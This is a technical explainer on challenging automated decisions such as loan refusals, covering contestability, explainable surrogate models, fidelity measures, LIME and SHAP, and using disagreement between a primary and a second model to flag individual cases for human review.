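# Explainable surrogate models for flagging and challenging automated decisions

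## What does it mean to challenge an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes from data, with little or no human judgement in the individual case. Lenders use such systems to approve or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and public bodies to award or stop benefits. Challenging such a decision means demanding that the organisation responsible review or reverse it. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) defines contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". A system does not meet this definition if people can submit complaints but nobody reads them.

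### From a score to a refusal

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender cannot yet know whether she will repay, so a model estimates the probability from the lender's records of her income, her age, and how much of her existing credit she uses. The lender approves applicants with an estimated repayment probability of 0.70 or more. The model gives her 0.62, and the lender refuses her. In this field, she is called the decision subject, the lender is the operator, and the model whose estimate determined the decision is the primary model.

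Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write down the general rule. Adapted to a lender that also approves at exactly the threshold, it reads

$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) \geq \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means approval, $\tau$ is the threshold, $\tilde{x}$ is the information on file and $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate. The hat and the tilde mark two places where things can go wrong. Nobody has the true probability that someone with her features repays, so the lender uses an estimate that a model learned from past borrowers. And the file may not match the facts about her.

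Someone at the lender chose the threshold, which is not part of the model. Freiesleben and colleagues treat that choice as an ethical decision about which mistakes to risk. A lender that cared only about expected profit would set the threshold at 0.70 if a default cost it about 2.3 times what a repaid loan earns (0.70 divided by 0.30). A lender with a mandate to widen access to credit might set it at 0.60, and the same applicant would then get her loan even though the model and her score had not changed.

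Freiesleben and colleagues describe two ways her refusal could be wrong. It is normatively incorrect if she would have repaid, because repayment is the fact the operator cares about. It is epistemically incorrect if her features warranted approval, meaning she would have cleared the threshold with accurate data and the true probability of repayment.

The first test is stranger than it looks. If the lender's scores are well calibrated, then 62 of every 100 applicants who score 0.62 go on to repay. The lender refuses all 100 and is wrong about 62 of them, and it accepted this when it set the threshold. An applicant who says only "I would have repaid" is therefore probably right, and has told the lender nothing that it had not already allowed for. To get anywhere she needs evidence about her own case that the score left out, or evidence that 0.62 is itself a mistake. (She could also argue that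 0.70 is too strict for anyone. That is a dispute about the lender's policy, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside.)

### Why the lender may not be able to give its reasons

With some models, finding a mistake in the score would be fairly easy. A logistic regression with a handful of inputs multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a loan officer can see how much an applicant's income helped and how much her credit use hurt. A random forest instead averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which splits applicants on several features in turn. The effect of the applicant's income then depends on everything else in her file, so there is no single weight for the loan officer to check.

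In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a "black box" as any AI system whose workings and rationale are opaque or inaccessible to human understanding. Its examples are neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. The ICO lists linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule lists among broadly interpretable models, but cautions that a regression or a tree becomes unreadable with enough inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interdependent variables. Seeing them would not help a layperson reason about its decisions.

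Secrecy can also make an automated decision harder to challenge. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020) note in *Fair and Responsible AI* that companies sometimes hide how a system works to protect trade secrets. By contrast, they write, a person affected by a human decision can usually ask the decision-maker why, and officials in high-stakes matters often have to record their reasons as they decide, which makes it harder to invent better ones afterwards.

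### What the explanation is for

In most of this literature, an explanation is an account of the internal logic that led a model to its output. Wachter and colleagues proposed a more modest kind, the counterfactual explanation, which states how the decision would have differed if certain inputs had been different. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. One can produce such a statement by changing the inputs and observing the output, without examining the model's internal logic.

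Whether an explanation is good depends on what its recipient wants to do with it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes: justification, recourse and contestability.

Justification is about whether the lender may use this model on anybody. The evidence is statistical and covers everyone the model scores. It includes the model's error rate on borrowers outside its training data, its performance across demographic groups, and whether race or gender are inputs. Experts produce this evidence, the public is entitled to know that it exists, and the developers and the operator bear the burden of proof. This evidence does not settle the applicant's case, because even a model with an excellent record is wrong about some people, and the record does not show whether she is one of them.

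Recourse is what a person can change about her situation to get a better decision next time. It is cooperative because both sides accept that the refusal was sound. Huang and Grote report two philosophical defences of recourse. One is that people need to plan their lives around predictable rules, and the other is that good advice gives them real options. Both defences seem right for someone the model judged correctly.

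Contestability concerns a decision already made, and the relationship is adversarial. Huang and Grote define it as giving the decision subject information solid enough to support a demand for revocation, which they use broadly to include review, correction or rerunning the procedure. The decision subject now has to find the error herself. For simplicity, Huang and Grote assume the decision is fully automated. If an official makes the final decision, she would also need to know how the official used the score, since people can misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one.

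Suppose the applicant in the specimen earns £30,000 and the lender tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. She can use this as recourse. But suppose she thinks the refusal was wrong because her file shows a missed payment that belongs to someone else with her name. The statement about income may still be true, but it doesn't address the missed payment. She would have to earn another £15,000 a year to outweigh an entry that should not be there, and even then she would only get a new decision on a later application, while the old refusal stands. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from a challenge by what has to change. Someone seeking recourse accepts that she would not have repaid and has to change both that fact and the decision, whereas someone making a challenge holds that the facts already favour her, so only the decision has to change.

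Seeking recourse and challenging a decision can call for opposite information. Huang and Grote give the example of telling a rejected job applicant that she would have had an interview if she were three years younger. This is worthless as recourse advice because she cannot act on it, but if the employer is not allowed to use age, it could be her best ground for a challenge. They conclude that the features relevant to recourse and those relevant to a challenge tend not to overlap, so no single counterfactual will serve both. This holds for discrimination, the case they discuss, but less well for errors of fact. A person can change her income, for example, and she can also contest an income that the lender recorded wrongly.

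An explanation may also concern the right feature but give too little information to support a challenge. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) reports a distinction between descriptive explanations, which set out how a system reached an output, and justificatory ones, which address why the decision was proper. It also reports the view that only justificatory explanations fully support a challenge. "Your score fell because of your postcode" is descriptive, and it doesn't tell the applicant why her postcode should count.

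### Where the interest in contestability came from

European law restricted automated decisions as early as 1995, in Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive. Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), added stronger safeguards, including an explicit right to contest certain solely automated decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) discusses this law alongside separate work in interface design. In 2017 Hirsch and colleagues built a system that scored psychotherapists on their sessions, and argued that the therapists should be able to correct its errors and record their disagreement.

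The subject gained some urgency because identifiable people had been harmed. The 2020 workshop paper by Lyons, Miller and Velloso cites teachers who lost their jobs and patients who lost medical benefits in error. The 2021 paper summarises findings by the AI Now Institute, a US research group, that US states had used algorithms without telling people that a decision had been made, or without telling them how to appeal.

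By 2019 the idea had entered official ethics guidelines from the European Union's expert group and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Australia went further and proposed contestability as a separate principle, which Lyons and colleagues believe no similar framework had done before. The draft stated that "there must be an efficient process" for challenge whenever an algorithm affects a person. By early 2020 the wording was "there should be a timely process", and it applied only to systems with a significant impact. Lyons and colleagues read all 116 public submissions on the draft and analysed the 65 that touched on contestability, appeal or redress. The respondents agreed that contestability was meant to protect individuals and should work much as it does for human decisions, but they disagreed about what it was.

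In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) observed that AI researchers had given the right to contest much less attention than the right to an explanation. Six years later, Freiesleben and colleagues make the same complaint about contestability and recourse. They mainly blame the lack of formal definitions, though they also mention that the law varies by country, that technical researchers are uneasy with legal concepts, and that operators have little incentive to give people evidence to use against them. This may understate the role of operators' incentives, since better definitions would help researchers but would not by themselves make a lender more willing to hear that it was wrong.

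### Running a second model beside the first

One proposal for making individual errors easier to find is to run an explainable model alongside the primary model, which still makes the decisions.

1. The primary model scores her application at 0.62, and the threshold turns the score into a refusal.
2. The explainable model runs on the same file and produces its own estimate, along with the reasons for it in a form that people can read.
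3. A rule that the lender fixed in advance compares the two results. The simplest rule asks whether they fall on opposite sides of 0.70.
4. If they do, the system records a flag on her case, with the reason: for instance, that the explainable model would have approved her, and which features account for that.
5. A reviewer, meaning a person with the power to change the decision, examines the case and lets the refusal stand or alters it.

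The explainable model can be a surrogate, which learns to reproduce the primary model's outputs, or an independent explainable model, which learns from real outcomes (here, whether past borrowers repaid) without using the primary model's outputs. A disagreement means something different in each case, since a surrogate may differ from the primary model only because it failed to reproduce it accurately.

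Running two models side by side is not unusual in finance, but their roles are usually the reverse of those discussed here. The ICO found that some banks and insurers use an interpretable model for decisions about customers and run an opaque "challenger" model alongside it, for comparison and to help choose the inputs. It advises organisations to document the challenger and hold it to the same explainability standards as the main model once its results reach the people making decisions. The same reasoning seems to apply to an explainable model whose flags go to a reviewer.

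Bank supervisors also use the word "challenge", but in a different sense from the applicant's. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, is non-binding. It calls for "effective challenge" of models by independent experts, and mentions interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models as ways to check a design. Those experts test whether the bank is justified in relying on the model. A bank could do all of this well without reviewing any individual customer's refusal.

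A flag and a challenge also differ in who starts them. The system raises a flag whether or not the applicant has complained or knows that a model scored her, so flags can cover people who would never have appealed. A challenge is a demand made by the applicant or by someone inside the organisation. She can challenge a decision that was never flagged, and a reviewer can act on a flag without her hearing of it. A flag does not mean that she is right. It may be enough to start a review (the triggering standard, in Huang and Grote's terms) but fall well short of what it takes to reverse the refusal (the overturn standard).

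She can also challenge more than the flag covers. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) distinguishes contesting one output, contesting the reasoning behind that output, and contesting the model as a whole. The comparison in step 3 is relevant to the first and, through the explainable model's reasons, perhaps to the second. It also depends on her file being accurate. If the missed payment is somebody else's, both models use the same false entry and may well both refuse her, in which case the rule finds no disagreement. The error will probably be found only if someone shows her the entry and she objects.

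## How is an explainable surrogate built, and how closely does it follow the primary model?

The lender builds a surrogate by running applications through the primary model, keeping the scores, and fitting a simpler model to predict them. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, call this "oracle coaching", with the primary model as the oracle. A global surrogate covers every case the primary model might decide, while a local surrogate covers only cases close to one applicant's.

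### Training a global surrogate

*An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics* (Moreira, Sindhgatta and colleagues, 2020) presents the procedure as a short algorithm, and the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* gives insurers nearly the same procedure. For the lender, it has four steps.

1. Collect applications like the ones the surrogate will have to handle, including applications that the lender refused.
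2. Run the primary model on each application and record its score.
3. Fit a readable model that predicts the recorded score from the same inputs.
4. Run both models on applications that played no part in step 3, and measure how closely their outputs match.

Step 2 gives a surrogate an advantage over a model trained on outcomes. The lender only finds out whether someone repays if it lends them money, so its repayment records contain very little about the people it refused. But it can get a primary-model score for anyone, including refused applicants and made-up ones. Training data for a surrogate is therefore easy to produce, and it covers the people most likely to bring a challenge.

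The lender could also record the decision instead of the score. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool that answers queries about decision trees, does this in its worked example, where a neural network labels the data and a tree at most three levels deep learns the labels. But applicants who score 0.69 and 0.20 are both recorded as "refused", so the surrogate cannot learn that the first nearly got the loan.

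For step 3 the usual choices are a tree, a rule list or an additive model. A tree splits applicants on one feature at a time. CART, the standard algorithm, tries the available features and cut-points and keeps the split that most reduces the spread of primary-model scores within the two resulting groups. It then repeats this inside each group until the groups become too small or too uniform to split. A new applicant follows the splits down to a final group, called a leaf, and receives the average primary-model score of the training applicants in that leaf. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the applicant determines her score. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the readings:

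$$g(x) = \beta_0 + s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_p(x_p)$$

A loan officer can draw each curve $s_j$ on paper, but the additive model cannot represent interactions, such as high credit use mattering only for people with low incomes.

Some surrogates are hybrids, such as SLIM, which was designed specifically for use as a surrogate and puts a small linear model in each leaf of a tree instead of a single average. It can therefore often use fewer splits. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of simplifying a random forest on 67 benchmark datasets and 11 simulated settings. SLIM did best overall at reproducing numerical predictions, which is the relevant case for a repayment score. inTrees, which extracts rules from the forest's own trees, did best at predicting categories. ART, which builds one new tree to represent the whole forest, gave the most compact results. The comparison covers only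 random forests, so it is weak evidence about surrogates for neural networks.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the primary model's outputs. One way to put a number on it is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two models give the same decision. Another is R-squared, which compares the scores themselves:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\hat{p}(x_i) - g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\hat{p}(x_i) - \bar{p}\right)^2}$$

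Here $\hat{p}$ is the primary model's score, $g$ is the surrogate's score, and $\bar{p}$ is the average primary-model score over the $n$ test cases. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every score exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than giving everybody the average score. On unseen cases, the value can be negative if the surrogate does worse than that.

Neither formula includes repayment. To measure accuracy, the lender would have to compare each score with whether the borrower later repaid. A surrogate with perfect fidelity copies every mistake the primary model makes because, as Moreira and colleagues point out, it also trains on the cases the primary model got wrong. If the surrogate also refuses our applicant, this is evidence about how the primary model works, but not evidence that she would have defaulted.

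High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is as accurate as the primary model. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports experiments in which linear surrogates closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the real outcomes less well, because they missed the small part of the network's behaviour that gave it its advantage. In some cases they also did worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data.

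Similar average errors don't show that a surrogate replicates the primary model's predictions. The Society of Actuaries article uses French motor insurance data to train a boosted-tree model, then a surrogate that is a generalised linear model, the kind insurers traditionally use for pricing. The two had nearly identical average errors, and the article concludes that the surrogate can replicate the boosted trees' predictions. But two models can have the same average error while overcharging different drivers. Showing replication requires comparing the models' outputs driver by driver, as the agreement rate and R-squared do.

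### Why a good average can hide a bad surrogate

Suppose the lender tests its surrogate on 1,000 unseen applications and the surrogate agrees with the primary model on 940. That 94% agreement rate needs a baseline for comparison. If the primary model approves 80% of these applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody would agree with it on 800.

Among the 100 applications whose primary-model scores lie nearest to 0.70, the two models agree on only 60. On the other 900, whose scores were further from it, they agree on 880, or about 98%. A tenth of the applications therefore account for two-thirds of the disagreements (40 of 60). A coin toss would match the primary model on about 50 of the 100 closest cases, so the surrogate is not much better than chance for people who narrowly missed approval, who seem likely to bring most of the disputes.

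A surrogate tree gives every applicant in a leaf the same score, which is the average of the primary model's scores for the training applicants in that leaf. Suppose those scores range from 0.62 to 0.76 and average 0.69. The surrogate scores all of these applicants at 0.69 and refuses them all, including those the primary model approved. A leaf with scores from 0.20 to 0.34 loses just as much detail, but none of its applicants are near the threshold, so the averaging doesn't change any decisions.

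A surrogate with a high R-squared can still often disagree with the primary model about applicants near the threshold. Suppose the primary model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the surrogate's typical error is 0.05. R-squared is then 1 − 0.05²/0.20², or about 0.94. If the errors are normally distributed, the surrogate puts an applicant with a primary-model score of 0.69 on the wrong side of the 0.70 threshold about 42% of the time. For our applicant at 0.62, this happens about 5% of the time.

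The lender should therefore measure fidelity separately at different distances from the threshold. It could also add more near-threshold applications in step 1, which is easy because the primary model can score as many as the lender wants. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends more generally that reports show where the global surrogate and local ones disagree and mark the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable. The Society of Actuaries article also lists uneven fit across subsets as a drawback of the method, and adds that there is no clear definition of a good surrogate.

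### What a closer fit costs in readability

The obvious remedy is a bigger surrogate. With enough splits, a tree could separate the people at 0.68 from the people at 0.72. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes the design problem as minimising a sum, which in simplified form is

$$\min_{g} \; \left[\, \text{infidelity}(g) + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity}(g) \,\right]$$

where complexity might be the number of rules or the depth of a tree, and $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity the designer will give up for a simpler model. Nothing in the mathematics determines $\lambda$. Someone at the lender has to decide what its reviewers can read.

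When a surrogate already follows the primary model closely, a small further gain in fidelity can require many more terms for a person to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), surrogates with a median of 128 terms reached an average R-squared of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's surrogate with 42 terms.

For tree-based primary models, the lender could build a surrogate that matches the primary model exactly. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to convert any random forest or boosted-tree model into a single tree that gives the same output for every possible input, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports. Their method finds the smallest such tree, but even that may be far too large for anyone to read. They also proved that checking whether a given tree is equivalent to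 a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

How much a rule set's length matters depends on who is reading it. Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski (2025), in *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules*, compared ordinary decision trees with a method that divides the data into regions and grows a small tree in each. The ordinary trees had between 185 and 882 rules, and the regional trees had about 7 to 27 each, at similar accuracy. Both were trained on real outcomes, so the comparison covers accuracy and readability but not fidelity. There were between 6 and 33 regions, so the saving in total rules is smaller than the saving per tree. On the electricity data, 25 regions with about 26 rules each make some 650 rules, more than the 550 in the single tree.

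But someone challenging a refusal, like our applicant, only needs to read the path that leads to her own leaf. An auditor checking the lender's entire policy has to read the whole tree. The path to a decision averaged about nine or ten conditions in the ordinary trees and three to six in the regional trees. Ten conditions are manageable if our applicant understands each of them.

### Fitting a surrogate to one case

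A local surrogate gives up on describing the primary model everywhere, and this lets it stay short. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For the loan applicant it works as follows:

1. Start from her file and generate several thousand altered versions, with a slightly higher income here and lower credit use there.
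2. Run the primary model on every altered version and record the scores.
3. Weight each version by how similar it is to her real file.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted scores, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

With $\hat{p}$ for the primary model, the formula is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\left(\hat{p}(z) - g(z')\right)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

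$x$ is her file, $z$ is an altered version, and $z'$ is the same version in a form people can read. $G$ is the set of permitted simple models. The sum is a squared error like the one in R-squared, but the weight $\pi_x(z)$ makes versions closer to her file count more. $D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A version identical to her file has weight 1, a version at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37, and a version at twice that distance has weight 0.02. $\Omega$ is the penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues exclude models with more than $K$ features by making their penalty infinite. In practice, they choose the $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 samples and a forest of 1,000 trees, this took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop.

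Near her file, each extra £1,000 of income might add 0.006 to her score, and each extra percentage point of credit use might subtract 0.004. These figures may be badly wrong for an applicant earning £90,000, whom LIME's explanation does not cover. A local surrogate can also be nonlinear. *ReasonX*, for example, trains a small decision tree on the neighbourhood, and its explanation is also valid only for the one case.

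Local fidelity needs its own test. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) generates 50,000 synthetic cases within a set radius of the case in question and computes the typical gap between the two models' outputs. That gap depends on the radius, since almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough region. Local fidelity also depends on the primary model. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the local R-squared of LIME's linear fit fell sharply as the researchers made the neural network it was explaining more complex, and small decision trees did little better once the network had more than two or three layers. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that if the primary model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating fidelity on the generated samples and showing it to the user. A lender that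 sends out LIME explanations without this estimate could easily calculate and include it.

### How much of the primary model an explanation contains

Until recently, it was hard to compare LIME with its competitors because they produce different kinds of output. Partial dependence plots (PDP) show, for each value of a feature, the average score the model would give if everybody had that value. Accumulated local effects (ALE) are similar curves that avoid some unrealistic combinations of inputs. SHAP takes the difference between one person's score and the average score and divides it among that person's features, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players.

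Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, put all four on one scale. If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turn each explanation into a set of curves, one per feature. To build SHAP's income curve, for example, they group many training cases into 20 income bands, average the contributions SHAP assigned to income within each band, and connect the averages. To predict a new case, they find the value on each curve that matches the person's data and add these values together. They fit only the overall level, so a good result must come from the explanation. As a check, they shuffled the values along each curve, and SHAP's R-squared against the model fell from 0.798 to −0.416.

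They ran this on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic ones, with four types of black-box model and 20 random splits into training and test data. Some of their results on the real data:

| Predictor | AUC against real outcomes | R² against the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four types) | 0.917 | n/a |
| Additive model fitted to real outcomes | 0.900 | not reported |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
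| Built from PDP | 0.890 | 0.702 |
| Linear model fitted to real outcomes | 0.883 | not reported |
| Built from ALE | 0.870 | 0.713 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

AUC is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It needs yes-or-no outcomes, which only eight of the 13 datasets have. AUC measures accuracy, and only the last column measures fidelity. The additive model in the second row is an independent explainable model.

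SHAP appears to describe the black box almost completely when judged by AUC, but less well when judged by fidelity. AUC depends only on how a predictor ranks people, so a predictor can do well on it while getting many individual scores wrong, and those scores matter to a lender with a fixed threshold. With the spread of 0.20 assumed earlier, an R-squared of 0.798 means a typical error of about 0.09, slightly more than the 0.08 by which our applicant fell short.

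LIME did poorly partly because its standard software shrinks the coefficients towards zero, which leaves the curves with roughly the right shape but too flat. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the curves, LIME's R-squared rose from 0.540 to 0.762, while SHAP's rose only to 0.823. The shrinkage would still mislead an applicant. If £1,000 of income is really worth 0.006 and the explanation gives 0.004, she will conclude that she needs another £20,000 when about £13,000 would be enough.

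The ranking also depends on whether the features are related to each other. Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up the PDP curves gives the best possible additive summary of the model when features are independent, and SHAP did slightly worse than PDP in all five synthetic designs with independent features. SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets. The likely reason is that PDP averages in the model's outputs for people who don't exist. To find the effect of a £15,000 income, for example, it assigns that income to everyone on file, including people with a £50,000 credit limit.

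The 13 real datasets cover topics such as wine quality, spam and breast cancer, but none is about lending, hiring or benefits. The researchers excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values, and curves can't distinguish between methods on such columns. That was reasonable for their purposes, but application forms contain many yes-or-no questions, so the figures may not apply to the decisions that people challenge.

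### Why two explanations of one refusal can disagree

If the methods differ this much on average, they will sometimes give one applicant conflicting reasons. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 of them had often run into explanations that disagreed about the same prediction. They counted explanations as disagreeing if the most important features differed, if their order differed, or if a feature pushed in opposite directions. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers measure agreement on the most important features as the fraction of the top $k$ features that two explanations share. If two top-five lists share three features, the agreement is 0.6.

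Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different quantities, and then both can be right. Suppose the primary model is linear near our applicant, each £1,000 of income adds 0.006 to the score, and her £30,000 is exactly the average among the lender's applicants. LIME estimates the slope, and may well rank income first. SHAP measures how far her income moved her score from the average score, so it gives income zero. The slope is more useful if she wants to know what would raise her score, but if she wants to know why she scored lower than other people, SHAP's zero is correct and the reason lies elsewhere in her file. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 understood that the raw numbers aren't comparable. They still expected the lists of top features to match, but this example suggests that the lists can differ too.

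Other disagreements come from how the method is set up and run. With a small $\sigma$, a LIME explanation describes the model's behaviour very close to her file, while a large $\sigma$ averages over a wider area where the slope may be different. LIME also generates its altered files at random, so two runs can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but Krishna and colleagues cite later work that found LIME and SHAP explanations inconsistent and unstable.

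When inputs are correlated, a surrogate can match the primary model's predictions but give false reasons for them. For example, if income and postcode are correlated, a surrogate that uses postcode can agree with a primary model that uses income in almost every case. The applicant might then accuse the lender of discriminating by neighbourhood when the primary model ignores her address. If the primary model used postcode and the surrogate used income, she might miss discrimination that does occur. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested for this by measuring whether each surrogate used the same variables as the forest, separately from whether it gave the same predictions. The two measures ranked the surrogates differently. In their classification simulations, the method that best matched the forest's use of variables selected the most typical of the forest's own trees, but it was not among their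 top choices for overall performance. A lender that wants reasons a reviewer can rely on should therefore check which variables the surrogate uses, because a fidelity score doesn't measure this.

There is no agreed way to settle these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An operator with something to hide could also pick whichever explanation suits it.

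### When the primary model reads free text

So far the inputs have been columns in a table, but an employer might instead give a cover letter to a language model and ask whether to interview the candidate. A letter has no columns for a tree to split on. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* notes that simple global surrogates such as rule lists and sparse trees work only when the inputs stand for things people recognise. The employer could have a person or another model extract readable facts from each letter ("five years' experience", "gap in employment") and train a surrogate on those. But the surrogate would miss anything the extraction left out, including tone and spelling, which may be what the language model responded to.

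Local surrogates adapt more easily to text, because one can delete parts of a text and observe how the output changes. LIME did this from the beginning, treating a document as a list of words that are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on message-header words such as "Posting" and "Host", a flaw that an accuracy figure would not have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

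Language models also make access harder. Many operators rent a model from a vendor and can't examine its internals, so it is tempting to study an open model and assume that the closed one works the same way. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested that assumption on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The stand-in here is another language model, neither simple nor trained to imitate the target, so this is a looser kind of surrogate than the lender's tree. The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read. For every question they recorded the model's log-odds $\ell(x)$, meaning the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Then they removed one sentence at a time and measured the change:

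$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

A large change in the answer after a sentence is removed means that the sentence mattered. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. Models that gave similar answers often differed in which sentences had influenced them, and the effects matched less well than the answers for every pair on this test. The closest pair, two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.956 for the answers and 0.826 for the effects.

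Some of the agreement on answers also arises because two competent models will both lean towards "true" when the correct answer is true. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.66 overall, but only 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was true and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was false. On questions that both models answered correctly, the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons closed and even reversed. But someone challenging a decision believes the model got her case wrong, so this result offers her little reassurance.

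Looking inside the open model doesn't help much either. Attention patterns, which record how strongly a model connects different parts of a text, were very similar across open models, with a median squared correlation of about 0.90, but they barely predicted which sentences changed the answer.

The employer would do better to delete sentences from the candidate's letter and query its own primary model each time, which needs no access to the model's internals. But the model must return more than a yes or no, and vendors don't always provide that. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they gave users no probabilities. With only yes-or-no answers, a sentence that moved the candidate from nearly accepted to clearly rejected would appear to have no effect. Deleting one sentence at a time can also miss the reason for a rejection. If the candidate mentions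 a career break twice, removing only one mention may change nothing.

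## How can a second model flag a single decision?

The lender trains its surrogate to reproduce the primary model's scores, which makes the surrogate an odd tool for finding decisions to question. A perfect surrogate would give every applicant the same score as the primary model, so comparing the two would never produce a flag, however bad the primary model was. A poor surrogate would often give different scores, but mostly because of its own errors, and reviewers would spend most of their time on those errors.

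Any gap between the two models is, strictly speaking, an error by the surrogate, but some of these errors are worth a reviewer's time. A surrogate short enough to read can capture only the main patterns in the primary model's scoring. If the primary model gives a few applicants lower scores because of an unusual combination of facts, the surrogate will score them like other people with similar files. The gap then shows that the primary model scored someone differently from its usual pattern. That may be a fault, or it may be the fine detail that makes the primary model more accurate than a simple one. The linear surrogates in *Faithful to What?* missed this kind of detail.

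A lender that wants to know more can look for other signals as well. A second model can produce three kinds of flag:

- The primary model departs from its surrogate, which suggests that it treated this applicant differently from most people like her.
- The primary model departs from an independent explainable model, which suggests that the repayment records of past borrowers support a different score.
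- The surrogate shows that the decision rests on a reason that the lender's rules forbid or that makes no sense. This needs no disagreement at all.

If the surrogate copies the primary model more closely, their outputs differ less often, so those differences produce fewer flags, but the surrogate's reasons become better evidence of what the primary model is doing. The comparison with the independent model stays the same because it doesn't use the surrogate.

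### Three scores for one applicant

The primary model gave our applicant 0.62, and the lender approves at 0.70. Suppose the surrogate gives her 0.74 and the independent model 0.77, so both would have approved her. To compare the gaps, it helps to convert each score $p$ to log-odds:

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| | Score | Log-odds | Gap from primary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model | 0.62 | 0.49 | n/a |
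| Approval threshold | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Surrogate | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| Independent model | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.72 |

Equal gaps in log-odds multiply the odds by the same factor. A gap of 0.56 means that the surrogate's estimate of her odds of repaying is about 1.7 times the primary model's, and a gap of 0.72 means it is about twice as high. Near 0 or 1, a large change in the odds appears as only a small change in probability. For example, going from 0.97 to 0.99 roughly triples the odds.

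The gap between the primary model (P) and the independent model (I) also splits into two parts, with the surrogate (S) in between:

$$\underbrace{\ell_P - \ell_I}_{-0.72} = \underbrace{(\ell_P - \ell_S)}_{-0.56} + \underbrace{(\ell_S - \ell_I)}_{-0.16}$$

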